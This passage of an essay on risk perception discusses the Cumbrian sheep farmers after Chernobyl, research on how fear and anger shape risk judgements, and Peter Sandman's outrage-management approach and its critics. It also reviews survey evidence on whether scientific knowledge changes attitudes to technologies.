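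When the interviewers asked farmers why they did not believe this, many began to talk about the 1957 fire. The interviewers realised that this was the answer, though at first they thought the farmers had changed the subject. The farmers could not check an isotope ratio, but they remembered how the same institutions had treated them before. They also remembered that the same scientists had just claimed, confidently and wrongly, that the fallout would have no effects and that the ban would be short.

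The farmers asked the ministry for measurements of caesium on the high fells from before Chernobyl. It sent them a document with only later data, and then some figures for the coastal strip. Nisbet confirms that nobody had taken measurements on the fells. Officials eventually admitted that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl and that the rest had come from other sources, including the 1957 fire and weapons tests. This nearly vindicates the farmer who thought that Chernobyl had "gone on top of" earlier contamination, but not his neighbours who insisted that none of it came from Russia.

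Nisbet counts about 9,000 British farms under the original restrictions, while Wynne says there were over 4,000. By August 1990, the number of restricted farms in England and Wales had fallen by about 90%. The last restrictions ended on 1 June 2012.

### How much the sheep farmers prove

The sheep farmers' case is too unusual to support the general argument that the public knows things experts don't, though it has become a standard example. Wynne described the Cumbrian hills as one of the few places in industrial Britain with such a strong traditional identity. The farmers had a lifetime of relevant experience, the scientists had made a gross error, and there was a secretive nuclear plant nearby. A person worried about a phone mast or a vaccine rarely has comparable knowledge. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argued in 2002 that the farmers were experts without certificates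 rather than laypeople. On their reading, the ministry should have consulted a wider range of experts, which is sensible advice but has little to do with the general public.

The farmers' expertise in grass, fences and markets also didn't cover the most damaging error, which was about how caesium behaves in peat. Some ecologists told Wynne's team that they had understood this and told the government, but that its mostly physics-minded advisers ignored them. Wynne thought the question of who knew what was extremely complex. If the ecologists were right, though, making better use of the scientists already available would have prevented the worst mistake.

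Wynne's larger conclusion holds despite these objections. Someone who cannot test a claim has to judge the person who makes it, and past conduct is relevant evidence. His account of the farmers' anger is less convincing. The farmers accused the scientists both of hiding what they knew and of refusing to admit that they didn't know. Wynne saw that these charges contradict each other if taken literally, but argued that they were consistent at a deeper level because both defended the farmers' identity as a skilled community. The difference still matters to anyone who wants to learn from the anger, because concealment calls for an inquiry into who lied, while overconfidence calls for better science and franker statements about its limits. Wynne's evidence for overconfidence is much stronger than his evidence for concealment.

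Many of the farmers in Wynne's study had relatives and neighbours who worked at Sellafield, and they would not repeat their suspicions to reporters. In 1977 most had stayed out of a public inquiry into a major expansion of the plant. Officials could easily have taken this silence for acceptance, and Wynne thought an efficient attitude survey would have recorded the farmers as "don't knows".

### What fear and anger take for granted

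Wynne's farmers were more angry than afraid, and some psychologists think that these emotions push people's judgements of risk in opposite directions. Being afraid partly means thinking that the situation is uncertain and outside one's control, while being angry partly means thinking, usually with some confidence, that somebody has done wrong and is to blame. Psychologists call these judgements appraisals. In 2000 Lerner and Keltner proposed that each emotion inclines people to see new events, even unrelated ones, in line with its appraisals. Earlier research had mostly sorted feelings into positive and negative, which suggested that fear and anger would have similar effects.

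*Fear, anger, and risk* (2001) reports experiments on how the two emotions affect people's judgements and choices about risk. In some, the researchers measured how fearful or angry participants generally were, and in another they aroused the emotion first. Participants estimated the chances of good and bad events in their own lives. Some also chose between a health programme that would certainly save 200 of 600 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600. Both save 200 people on average, so the choice shows how willing someone is to take a risk. Fearful people were more pessimistic and preferred the safe option. Angry people were more optimistic and took more risks, and their estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people.

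After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Lerner and her colleagues repeated the test on a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. Schneier's *Security Perception* (2008) reprints their account of the method. They tried out news clips about the attacks and picked some that made viewers afraid and others that made them angry. In November, participants answered questions at home through their television sets. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003) reports that fear raised people's estimates of risk and made them plan more precautions, while anger lowered both. The pattern was the same whether the researchers had aroused the emotion or people already felt it. Men were less pessimistic than women, and differences in emotion explained 60 to 80% of that gap. ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003) adds that angry people supported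 tougher policies.

The experiment supports the idea that fear and anger contain different judgements, but gives much less support to the idea that those judgements are true. The average respondent estimated a roughly 20% chance of being hurt in a terrorist attack within a year, which would mean more than 50 million casualties across the whole population. Fear made this error worse and anger reduced it, but there is no reason to think angry people knew more about the terrorists' plans. The emotions also affected estimates of routine risks such as catching flu, although a news clip about terrorism contains no information about flu.

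Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003), in *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center*, found that living within 100 miles of the attack in New York was related to survey respondents' estimates of terrorist risks but not to their estimates of routine risks. Distance from a likely target is at least relevant to the risk of terrorism, so this result was not leakage of the kind described above.

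Later research has found a more mixed pattern. In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) repeated the first three of the 2001 experiments with 780 Americans. The results supported the theory for people's general optimism and for good and ambiguous events. They did not support it for willingness to take risks or for bad events, which are the subject of disputes about dangerous technologies. Chambers (2024) published the peer reviews of this work in *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*, where one reviewer called the replication "partially successful".

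How fear and anger affect caution also depends on the source of the risk. In *Emotion, Decision, and Risk*, Tamar Kugler and colleagues had people write something that made them afraid or angry, then gave them choices with real money at stake. Fearful people avoided risk more than angry people did when the choices involved lotteries, as in the earlier studies, but angry people avoided it more when the risk lay in what another person might do. That makes sense if anger is partly a judgement about people. Someone living near a chemical plant faces both kinds of risk, because a valve may fail and a manager may cut corners, so anger could either lower or raise their estimate of the danger.

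### Emotions as moral perception

Sabine Roeser, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, argues most fully in *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* (2018) that emotions can be perceptions of the moral side of a risk. A risk assessor may calculate correctly that a waste site will cause one death in a hundred years. The calculation omits whether the neighbours agreed to the site and why the last four sites also went to poor districts. In Roeser's view, someone who feels indignant on the neighbours' behalf is perceiving these moral aspects of the risk.

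Roeser argues that sympathy and indignation are partly judgements, and she rejects the common view that reason deals with the facts while emotion gets in the way. She thinks a person who felt nothing would be worse at deciding which risks are acceptable. She cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio's work with patients whose brain injuries had dulled their emotions. Their intelligence was intact, but they often made disastrous practical decisions.

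She thinks emotions can be mistaken, just as sight can. People correct a visual mistake by looking again, and they can correct an emotion with facts or with another emotion. A man who fears that a proposed wind farm will spoil his view may feel differently once he sympathises with people who live beside a coal plant.

The comparison with eyesight has a weakness, though. Two people who disagree about a crack can measure it, but if they disagree about whether nuclear waste wrongs future generations, each may consult their feelings and become more convinced. The philosopher Michael Brady drew a more modest conclusion in *Emotional Insight* (2013). He argued that an emotion makes people look for reasons, and that any reasons they find justify their judgment, rather than the emotion itself. This view suits a regulator better, because it implies that engineers should recheck a dam when residents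 are alarmed about it, without treating the alarm as evidence of a crack.

### Anger that does no good

People often advise the angry to calm down for their own sake. Residents who shout at a public meeting, for example, may only persuade officials to stop holding meetings. Amia Srinivasan, a philosopher at Oxford, examined this advice in *The Aptness of Anger* (2018). The paper opens with a 1965 Cambridge Union debate in which the conservative writer William F. Buckley answered the novelist James Baldwin partly by warning that black Americans' anger would be self-defeating.

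Srinivasan replies that whether anger is apt is a separate question from whether it helps. In her sense, anger is apt if the thing really happened, it was a wrong and not just a disappointment, the person is angry for that reason, and the anger is in proportion. Because none of these conditions depends on consequences, counterproductive anger can still be apt, and she thinks it has some value. She compares it to appreciating beauty. Someone who knows from a guidebook that a painting is beautiful may still miss something if she feels nothing in front of it, and someone who knows that an injustice has occurred but feels no anger may miss something in the same way.

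The victim of a wrong may then have to choose between feeling the anger that fits it and doing what serves her interests. Srinivasan calls this an "affective injustice", a second wrong added to the first. She accepts that the victim may sometimes have better reason to stay calm. But the victim then gives up a fitting response, and those who recommend calm seldom mention that loss.

Her examples come from racism and personal betrayal, but the distinction also applies to risk. If a Cumbrian farmer's temper made the ministry slower to pay him, he had a reason to control it, and he still had a grievance. His anger may have been a fitting response to the way officials treated him, but nobody could use it to estimate the caesium in his lambs.

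### Values or mistakes

*Fear of Democracy*, the reply by Kahan, Slovic and colleagues to Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear*, applied a similar idea to politics. Kahan's group thought that people mostly act as "cultural evaluators", who judge a risky activity by whether it belongs in the kind of society they want, and whose emotions express that judgement. Economists, they wrote, imagine ordinary people weighing costs and benefits correctly, while Sunstein imagines them trying to and failing.

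The evidence came from a survey that placed about 1,800 Americans on two scales, one from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian. These outlooks predicted what people thought about the dangers of guns, pollution and abortion better than education, income or political ideology did. On guns, egalitarian communitarians feared accidents and murders, while hierarchical individualists feared that law-abiding people would be unable to defend themselves. Ordinary errors alone would be unlikely to divide so neatly between political opponents.

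Kahan's group concluded that an agency of insulated experts would overrule people's values while claiming only to correct their miscalculations. They also did not want governments simply to obey public fears, because one group's fears may express its wish to impose its way of life on another. They preferred open debate and policies that people with different outlooks could accept without feeling defeated.

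Sunstein replied in *Misfearing: A Reply* (2006). He accepted that culture influences what people fear, but denied that this was an alternative to his own explanation. In his view, people make mistakes both by picking up beliefs from those around them and by letting their moral and political commitments bias their view of the facts. He argued that whether guns in the home prevent deaths or cause them is a question of fact, which a person's outlook can't settle.

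Sunstein is right on that point, and it weakens the case for listening to fear more than Kahan's group acknowledged. If someone's outlook predicts that she will fear nuclear power regardless of the reactor, other people can learn a lot about her from her fear but very little about the reactor.

A lack of fear can also reflect a person's outlook. Kahan's group found that the gap between men's and women's worry about risk, which Lerner's team had explained by emotion, came largely from white men with hierarchical and individualist outlooks, who were unusually unworried. Both explanations could be true if outlook helps determine who gets frightened. In that case, an official who treats the calmest person as a neutral judge of the facts may simply be favoring that person's outlook.

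### When fear or anger does not fit

An emotion can be evidence of a problem even if it is sometimes mistaken. How much evidence it provides depends on how often people would feel it if nothing were wrong. Suppose that one chemical plant in ten is badly run, and that neighbours become angry at 80% of the bad plants and 20% of the good ones. Out of a hundred plants, 8 bad and 18 good plants will have angry neighbours. The chance that a plant with angry neighbours is badly run is therefore about 31%, up from 10% for plants in general, which is enough to justify inspecting the plant but not closing it. If an availability cascade makes neighbours equally angry at good and bad plants, their anger provides no evidence.

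A fear does not fit if the harm cannot happen, or if the person is already well protected but does not believe it. It is also suspect if it stays the same when the danger changes. Examples are probability neglect and a fear that is just as strong after a factory removes the chemical that caused it. A third sign is inconsistency, when someone who is terrified of one risk calmly accepts a larger one. This sign can mislead, because the risks may differ in ways that matter to that person, as they did for the parents in the whooping cough example.

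Anger is misplaced if nobody caused the harm, if the person blamed could not have known about it or prevented it, or if those exposed had agreed to the risk knowing the facts. By this standard, the farmers' anger at the scientists' manner is well justified. Perhaps no one at the ministry could have known in June 1986 how caesium behaves in peat, though the ecologists' testimony makes that doubtful. But the scientists could have said they were unsure and later admitted the mistake. The charge that they had known all along would be easier to refute, since ministry papers showing that officials sincerely expected the ban to last three weeks would be enough.

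New evidence about a hazard can also undermine people's fear without undermining their anger. In 2010 and 2011 the Food Standards Agency, which had taken over from the ministry, surveyed sheep in the restricted areas. Nisbet reports that even people who ate a lot of the lamb would receive an average radiation dose of less than 0.09 millisieverts a year, well below the usual reference level of 1. This gave shoppers who were still afraid of Cumbrian lamb good reason to stop, but it gave farmers no reason to stop being angry about what officials had told them in 1986.

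## Outrage as something to manage or to arouse

Peter Sandman takes a more practical interest in public fear than Sunstein, who asks whether it is correct, or Wynne and Roeser, who ask what can be learned from it. Sandman, who left Rutgers University in 1995 to work full time as a risk communication consultant, asks whether people are more or less upset than the danger warrants and what a company or agency can do about it.

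### The formula

In *Responding to Community Outrage*, Sandman (1993) traces his approach to a speech called "Apathy Versus Hysteria", which he began giving in 1985 to explain why people underestimate some risks and overestimate others. By 1987 he had decided that managers in industry and government cared more about the gap between the risks that worry experts and those that worry the public. He renamed the speech "Hazard Versus Outrage" and gave versions of it about 200 times over the next five years.

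Peter Sandman's formula is "Risk = Hazard + Outrage". "Hazard" is his word for what risk assessors usually call risk, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. "Outrage" is everything else about a risk that people worry about and experts tend to ignore. He uses the word for both fear and anger, and for both the conduct that upsets people and their reaction to it. He admits that it is ambiguous.

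Sandman's formula "Risk = Hazard + Outrage" is a slogan. Nobody can do the addition, because hazard can be counted in deaths per year but outrage has no unit. He offers engineers R = f(H,O) instead, which means only that risk depends on both in some way. In a true sum, the same outrage would add the same amount at any level of hazard, but one of his own examples shows otherwise. If a sniper has a 1 in 3 chance of shooting you today, you will take the threat seriously whatever else you feel about it. At 1 in 3,000 or 1 in 300,000, he thinks, your reaction will depend on outrage and not on the number.

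Sandman estimates a correlation of about 0.2 between how hazards rank by the number of people they kill in a year and how they rank by how much they upset people. Deaths would account for only 4% of the variation in how upset people are. He gives no source for the figure, which must depend on which hazards are on the list. Like Slovic, he attributes the low correlation mainly to experts and the public meaning different things by "risk".

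In a typical dispute people are outraged and also overestimate the hazard, and Sandman believes that the outrage usually causes the overestimate. He supports this with a thought experiment in which a scientist persuades a calm audience that broccoli causes more cancer than dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and someone then asks which one the EPA should regulate. Sandman is sure the audience would still say dioxin, so correcting the error would not have changed what they wanted regulated. But nobody ran this experiment, and the audience could have a good reason for their answer, since people get some benefit from eating broccoli and none from swallowing dioxin. Sandman notes in a footnote that there is strong evidence that broccoli reduces some cancers.

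### Twelve things that upset people

Sandman names twelve main components of outrage:

| Less upsetting | More upsetting |
|---|---|
| Voluntary | Coerced |
| Natural | Industrial |
| Familiar | Exotic |
| Not memorable | Memorable |
| Not dreaded | Dreaded |
| Chronic | Catastrophic |
| Knowable | Not knowable |
| Controlled by the person at risk | Controlled by others |
| Fair | Unfair |
| Morally irrelevant | Morally relevant |
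| Trusted source | Untrusted source |
| Responsive process | Unresponsive process |

Sandman's eight lesser sources of outrage include harm to children, harm to future generations and victims whom people can identify. Much of his list resembles Slovic's survey findings, including the dread factor. Sandman confirmed his debt to Slovic and his colleagues when answering a reader's question in *Outrage at a company by governments, suppliers, or competitors*.

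Slovic used these qualities to explain people's judgements, whereas Sandman treats many of them as things a company can change. In his example, someone who chooses to ski is on holiday, but someone whom kidnappers force to ski down the same slope is being assaulted. A company can't make its factory natural, but it can make the risk more voluntary. Sandman suggests that it give the town money to hire its own expert, negotiate compensation and promise in writing not to build without an agreement. He argues that people find it much less risky to consider a proposal when they are free to refuse it.

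### Calming people about a small hazard

When people are more upset than the hazard warrants, Sandman recommends what he calls outrage management. He argues in *The Outrage Industries* that excessive outrage about small hazards comes mainly from the unresponsive and untrustworthy behaviour of the organizations responsible for them. His remedy is for these organizations to listen, admit past faults and present problems, apologise, share control, and give critics credit for any improvement.

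Sandman describes a case in New Jersey, where thousands of barrels of mildly radioactive soil stood on street corners for several years. Bus drivers whose routes passed the barrels asked for radiation detectors. The state's environmental commissioner refused because he expected no measurable radiation and so saw no scientific case for providing them. His refusal convinced the drivers that he was hiding something. Sandman thinks the commissioner should have predicted what the detectors would show, asked the drivers for their own prediction, and given them the detectors. The drivers would then have seen for themselves that there was no measurable radiation, or discovered the commissioner's mistake if he was wrong.

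Managers find it harder to give critics credit. Sandman admires a plant manager in Texas who told residents that the fish were back in the creek. The manager said that pollution from his plant had killed the earlier fish, and that the plant had since cut this pollution by more than 90%. He said the company had acted because its lawyers had warned of tighter rules and lawsuits, and because the managers' own families and neighbours had made it clear that standards were changing, not out of love for fish. "Don't thank us," he told the residents, "the credit is all yours." Sandman reports that few listeners ask for proof that the fish are back, and takes this as a sign of how credible the speech is. It is also a reason for caution, because listeners would find the speech just as convincing if the fish had not returned.

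Most of the evidence that outrage management works consists of stories like these, usually about clients Sandman does not name. He explains that companies avoid boasting about such successes because neighbours might then suspect the apology was a trick. In 1993 he thought it might be too early to talk about success and failure.

Outrage management differs from supplying facts mainly in the order of the steps. Sandman insists that a company must explain the hazard and reduce it where it can, but he thinks the company has to deal with people's anger first, because angry people search the data for evidence to use against the company. An official who followed the deficit model would have given the bus drivers a table of radiation readings.

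Sandman's approach stops short of letting the public decide. He wants companies to share control, for instance through community panels, but he lets the companies choose how much. He even explains how a company can respectfully build over a neighbourhood's objections, by admitting that the residents probably can't stop the project and offering to negotiate while they still have some bargaining power.

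### Raising concern, and helping people bear it

The opposite job is precaution advocacy, which means alarming people who are too calm about a serious hazard. Sandman (2003) advises communicators to find a short, interesting message, because the audience isn't paying attention. Communicators have little need to listen, since people who haven't thought about a risk have few objections to discuss.

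Sandman also worked on radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. New Jersey officials estimated that 30% of homes in the north of the state had enough of it to give residents a 1 to 3 in 100 lifetime risk of lung cancer. The estimate was hotly disputed and combined smokers with non-smokers, but it was far above the level at which the state would regulate a factory. Yet householders would not spend $20 on a test. Sandman remarked that they would certainly test if a corporation were going door to door putting radon in basements. If a woman says that she has lived in her house for twenty years and feels fine, an official could ask what she would do if a company had been pumping the gas into her basement all that time, and then tell her the price of the test. The comparison is fair about the size of the risk, but it persuades by arousing anger at a culprit who doesn't exist.

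Sandman sees something similar in the campaign against smoking. He estimates that second-hand smoke accounted for less than 10% of the hazard of smoking but about 90% of the outrage. He thinks the resulting restrictions saved tens of thousands of lives, nearly all of them smokers'. If he is right, campaigners reduced the danger to smokers by making people angry about the much smaller danger of second-hand smoke.

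Until 2001, Sandman thought communicators could do little when hazard and outrage were both high. The attacks of 11 September changed his mind, and he added crisis communication, which aims to help people bear a fear they are right to feel. The communicator admits uncertainty, avoids reassuring people too much and gives them things to do.

After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, residents complained on television that the authorities had left them to die. Officials replied by praising the rescuers. Sandman wanted them to concede that there had been "awful glitches" in getting supplies to those who most needed them, and that they should have acted sooner on warnings about the levees. Sandman (2008) explains this advice in *Managing Justified Outrage* by arguing that fear of the crisis makes people protect themselves, while anger at the people managing it distracts them. This distinction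 suits the people managing the crisis, but anger at a slow rescue can also speed it up.

Sandman also recommends starting with a high estimate of the risk while the facts are uncertain. After the Three Mile Island accident, Pennsylvania's health department warned people not to drink local milk because it expected to find radioactive iodine. After several weeks of tests found none, it withdrew the warning, and sales recovered fully. The company that ran the reactor first said everything was under control, then repeatedly had to admit that things were worse. By the time it had good news, nobody believed it. The department's caution probably helped, but the department also had the advantage of not having caused the accident.

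Sandman calls it the "sweet spot" when hazard and outrage are both moderate, and people are interested enough to listen and calm enough to take things in. Suppose a factory has cut its toxic emissions by 27% but still releases 54 tons a year, and a curious neighbour asks whether that is a lot. The manager can tell her what the chemicals are, how far they travel and what nobody knows about their effects, and can agree that 54 tons is still too much. According to Sandman, only this audience really wants the technical details. The deficit model also works best with this audience.

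### Who decides that the hazard is low?

A communicator has to know how large the hazard is before deciding whether to calm people or alarm them. Sandman says he can't judge this himself. He addresses his book to officials and managers who already believe the public's concern is excessive. In practice, then, the client makes that judgment, and the client is often the company that created the hazard.

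Sandman replies that experts are usually right about the size of a risk, although he mentions radiation and DDT as cases where most of them were wrong at first. Such judgements can also be unsettled, as they were for dioxin. In 1991 a federal agency tried to lower its estimate of dioxin's toxicity, after industry had played a major part in the reassessment. The EPA later announced that dioxin looked more dangerous than scientists had thought. A company that had calmed its neighbours by citing the 1991 reassessment would then have had to alarm them.

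Sandman considers it unethical to reduce people's outrage about a really dangerous project, because they need it to defend themselves. He adds that such attempts are unlikely to work. That prediction is hard to reconcile with his central claim that outrage has very little to do with hazard. If apologies and advisory panels calm the neighbours of a safe plant, they should also calm the neighbours of a dangerous one, at least until something goes wrong. The radon case suggests that people can stay calm about a 1 in 100 chance of cancer, although they will notice a 1 in 3 chance of being shot.

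Some of his techniques offer protection against this. According to a compilation of Sandman's advice by Rusty Cawley, a public relations adviser at Texas A&M University, a company should study a hazard jointly with its critics, in a way that would prevent it from cheating even if it wanted to. Sandman also advises a company that says an accident is impossible to sign a contract to pay a huge penalty if one happens. Managers who know that the hazard is high will be reluctant to do either. But these safeguards are optional, and a company with something to hide can make the apologies without them.

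### The public relations charge

*Advice on Making Nice* (Burton, 1999) is the best-known case against Sandman as a public relations man. It appeared in the newsletter of the Center for Media & Democracy, a group that campaigns against the public relations industry. Burton reported that Sandman charged $650 to $1,200 an hour, and that his clients had included Exxon, Du Pont, Union Carbide and Shell, as well as the EPA and the Environmental Defense Fund.

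Burton's main charge was that Sandman's method splits moderate activists from radical ones. When Shell planned a gas project in the Peruvian rainforest, it drew on Sandman's approach and invited about 90 groups to workshops. The groups could discuss how the project should go ahead, but not whether it should. Shell later withdrew, citing costs and a disagreement with the government. Sandman recalled with approval that some of the groups then lobbied the government on Shell's behalf. He has been open about this side of the method, noting in a passage Cawley quotes that critics offered a joint study must either take part or "marginalize themselves by refusing to participate".

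Burton also asked whether Shell deserved the condemnation it received after Nigeria's military government hanged the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa and other activists in 1995. Saro-Wiwa had led protests by the Ogoni people, on whose land Shell worked. Sandman called the outrage "absolutely legitimate" but said there was nothing Shell could have done, and he described the Ogoni campaign as an armed rebellion. Andy Rowell, a writer who had followed the company for years, told Burton that the campaign was non-violent and that Sandman was relying on his client's version of events. A consultant who gets his facts from the company can easily mistake a serious wrong for a communication problem.

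The apologies Sandman recommends have also drawn suspicion. After a 1990 oil spill off California, BP's chief executive said that the company's lawyers did not think BP was at fault, but that the company felt at fault and would act accordingly. Cawley presents this response as a model. He also quotes an Australian journalist who summed up the approach as "all contrition, but no admission of liability".

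Some of Sandman's advice would require his clients to give up money or power. In 1995 Greenpeace led protests against Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil platform, at sea. Sandman told the company to set aside the full cost of disposal on land and let environmental groups decide whether to spend all of it on the platform or some of it on other causes. Shell declined. He also told Burton that secretly funding front groups was "both dishonorable and stupid", and that he would not help to keep tobacco sales high. Companies also seem to find the method hard to accept. According to *Three Ways to Manage Controversies* (2016), published by AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, people who want to conciliate opponents usually lose internal arguments to those who want to rally supporters or win over neutrals.

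Paul Gilding, a former head of Greenpeace International who had worked alongside Sandman, told Burton that opening companies to their communities could make the companies more accountable, but that it often also equipped them to fight those communities more effectively.

### When the opponents are right

In 2008 Sandman discussed a harder problem involving three clients. One wanted to build an oil pipeline, another to open a city laboratory for dangerous infectious diseases, and the third to extract gas from shale. Sandman did not think any of these projects unacceptably dangerous, but he judged that many people nearby would lose more than they gained, so their opposition was rational. He still thought his clients should try to make them less angry.

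Sandman's main example is a power company that wanted to build a wind farm near a small town and had been pretending not to understand why anyone would object. He advised the company to admit that wind turbines are noisy, that most people find them ugly, and that the town had good reason to oppose them. The company then told residents that its political advisers thought the town could delay the project but not stop it, and urged them to get their own advice. It said that fighting them would cost about $8 million, which it would rather spend on making the wind farm a better deal for the town. Community leaders later replied that their support was worth more like $15 million, and the negotiation began.

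Sandman thinks this is better for both sides, because outraged people care more about making the company lose than about winning themselves. But anger also brings people to meetings. He acknowledges that officials respond to the number of passionate opponents, so a company that calms its critics may get approval for a project that most local people rightly but mildly oppose. He calls this "an obvious dilemma for society" and replies that activists do the reverse when they rouse a minority to stop a project that most people mildly support. That may be a fair description of politics, but it does little for residents who were right about a project and lost because a consultant had calmed them down.

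Anger matters even more to people with little formal power. Sandman says there were always ethical reasons to treat them decently, but he tells companies to decide on business grounds whether to soothe their outrage or put up with it. The business reason for decency is that angry people can cause delays and damage a company's reputation. Residents who calm down before they have a binding agreement give up some of their leverage. Srinivasan's point about what people lose by giving up fitting anger also applies, except that here the person recommending calm works for the other side.

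Sandman agrees with Breyer and Sunstein that when experts and the public disagree about the size of a hazard, the experts are more likely to be right. He agrees with Slovic and Wynne that people also object to coercion, secrecy and unfairness, and that a lower estimate of deaths does not answer those objections. In 2008 Sandman widened "hazard" to include noise and lost property value, which residents can judge at least as well as an engineer. They can't judge a cancer risk the same way, so they still depend on the company's figure unless they have their own expert or a detector like the one the bus drivers wanted.

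## Does more information change what people think of a risk?

Sandman would explain a hazard only after dealing with people's anger, and Sunstein knew of no strategy that reliably calms people about an unlikely danger. If they are right, the deficit model is poor psychology, whatever one thinks of its politics. The model claims that people who know more about a technology are more favourable to it, and that giving people the facts changes their minds. Both its critics and its defenders tend not to distinguish these two factual claims. Surveys can test the first but not the second, because people who already liked a technology may have learned more about it for that reason. Testing the second requires an experiment that randomly assigns who receives the information.

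### A small correlation in forty countries

Sturgis and Allum (2004), in *Science in society*, saw no need for the split between surveys and interviews that had divided British researchers in the 1980s. Critics of the deficit model held that people's attitudes depend on how well they understand the politics, money and regulation around science, which researchers can also measure with a survey. Sturgis and Allum used a 1996 British survey to test both this idea and the deficit model. Knowledge clearly mattered to attitudes, but the different kinds of knowledge interacted, so knowing more science did not affect everybody's attitudes in the same way.

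Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, then gathered 193 national surveys from 40 countries, nearly all from between 1989 and 2004. They reanalysed the original answers instead of relying on published results, which reduces the bias from journals preferring striking findings. "Knowledge" meant a score on a true-or-false quiz, with statements such as "lasers work by focusing sound waves". Within each survey, they estimated how closely quiz scores correlated with attitudes, holding age, sex and education constant, then averaged the 499 estimates.

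The average correlation was 0.08. Someone who scored one standard deviation above the mean on knowledge, which is better than about 84% of the population, was on average 0.08 standard deviations more favourable. If half of a country supported a technology and the whole correlation were cause and effect, raising everybody's knowledge by a full standard deviation would increase support from 50% to about 53%, and that would take an enormous campaign. The change might decide a referendum, but the country would still be almost evenly divided.

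The figure also depends on the subject. Adding up the coefficients in the model that Allum and colleagues fitted gives these estimates:

| Attitude towards | General science quiz | Biology and genetics quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Science in general | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear power | 0.12 | no data |
| Genetically modified (GM) food | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Environmental science | −0.03 | 0.12 |

The nuclear figure comes closest to measuring fear, since a typical question was how dangerous power stations are. People who knew more science were slightly less worried, as Fremlin would have hoped. For GM food, general scientific knowledge made almost no difference, but knowledge of biology made some. Allum and colleagues concluded that knowledge matters most when it concerns the technology in question. They admitted it was strange that biology quiz scores predicted attitudes to environmental science even better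 than attitudes to GM food.

The slightly negative figure for environmental science may come from the wording of the questions. One asked whether modern science will solve environmental problems "with little change to our way of life". Agreement presumably counted as a favourable attitude, but a well-informed person could easily disagree. Any survey that treats approval as the attitude that knowledge should produce has a similar problem. Allum and colleagues cite earlier British research in which people who knew more science were more hostile to research on human embryos. They also cite a study in which the most positive and the most negative views of agricultural biotechnology both came from the people who knew most about it.

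The general correlation has held up. Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, used a 2018 survey of 149,014 people in 144 countries, many of them far poorer than those in the earlier work. People who knew more were more positive about science in every country except Morocco, and the overall correlation was 0.16, compared with 0.14 in 2008. But the knowledge score, which Sturgis and colleagues call sub-optimal, came from three very easy questions, one of which asked whether the person had ever heard of a vaccine. The attitude questions asked whether science benefits people, and someone can believe that it does and still fear a nuclear reactor.

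Researchers can also use such surveys to estimate what the public would think if everyone knew as much as its best-informed members do now. *Attitudes to biotechnology* did this for genetic science. Knowledge appeared to play an important part, but how it related to a person's views varied with the application and the person's social position. The study found no support for a simple deficit model.

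### Strong opponents who know least

A small average correlation could still hide a large gap in knowledge among the strongest opponents, who matter most in a controversy. Fernbach, Light and colleagues (2019) looked for such a gap in *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least*. They asked 501 American adults to rate their opposition to GM food and their concern about it from 1 to 7, and to rate how well they understood it. The participants then judged fifteen scientific statements, such as "electrons are smaller than atoms", and gained or lost up to three points on each depending on how sure they were.

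With each extra point of opposition, people on average scored 1.35 points lower on the knowledge test and rated their own understanding 0.26 points higher. The most extreme opponents scored about 8 points lower than the mildest, a moderate difference on a test with possible scores from −45 to 45.

This is the survey evidence most favourable to the deficit model. In a follow-up by Fernbach and colleagues, 73% of people gave food safety or health as their main reason for opposing GM food, and extreme opponents gave it more often than moderate ones. Knowing some genetics is relevant to that concern, though it may not matter to people who object on moral or environmental grounds. The pattern of more extreme opponents knowing less also appeared for gene therapy. It was weaker in France and Germany, where the fall in knowledge was too small to be statistically reliable, but a larger European survey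 found it in 20 of 25 countries.

These findings are better evidence that opponents of GM food lack knowledge than that giving them information would change their minds. People who think they already understand GM food have no reason to read a leaflet about it. Fernbach and colleagues also didn't teach participants about GM food, so they could not tell whether learning more would have softened opponents' views.

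### Knowledgeable people who disagree most

For climate change, Fernbach and colleagues found no reliable link between knowledge and rejecting the scientific consensus. An earlier study by Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy*, was more damaging to the deficit model. The researchers asked 1,540 Americans to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10 and gave them a science quiz and some arithmetic problems. If people worried too little about climate change because they lacked knowledge, those who knew more should have been more worried. They were very slightly less worried, with risk ratings correlating at −0.05 with science scores and −0.09 with arithmetic scores.

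Kahan and his colleagues then divided people by cultural outlook, using the same two scales as in their earlier dispute with Sunstein. Egalitarian communitarians rated the risk at 7.4 on average and hierarchical individualists at 3.15. The best-informed members of each group were further apart, not closer together as they should have been if ignorance caused the disagreement. As scores rose, egalitarian communitarians became a little more worried (a correlation of 0.08) and hierarchical individualists a little less (−0.12). The gap over nuclear power also widened, so a favourable average like the one Allum and colleagues found can hide a growing split.

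Kahan and colleagues thought each person was behaving sensibly. An Oklahoma oil refinery worker who worries about climate change may lose friends, while his opinion will have no measurable effect on the temperature. So it is in his interest to agree with the people around him, and if he is good with numbers, he can find better reasons for doing so. But this harms everybody else, because the country fails to agree on facts it needs.

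That explanation may be right, but the survey is weak evidence for it. Kahan's group called it provisional and asked for experiments. The correlations within each group are tiny compared with the gap of more than four points between the groups. The quiz covered physics and biology, not the climate, so we can't tell from these data whether a refinery worker who took a course in climate science would become more sceptical. In *Yale study concludes public apathy over climate change unrelated to science literacy* (2012), a university press release, Kahan said that more information could help resolve the conflict, provided that accepting it did not feel like betraying one's own side.

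The two studies differ mainly in how people's opinions affect their relationships. Liberals and conservatives opposed GM food about equally in the survey by Fernbach and colleagues, so an American could change her mind about it without going against her political group. If she changed her mind about climate change, she might have to break with her friends.

### Corrections that work, up to a point

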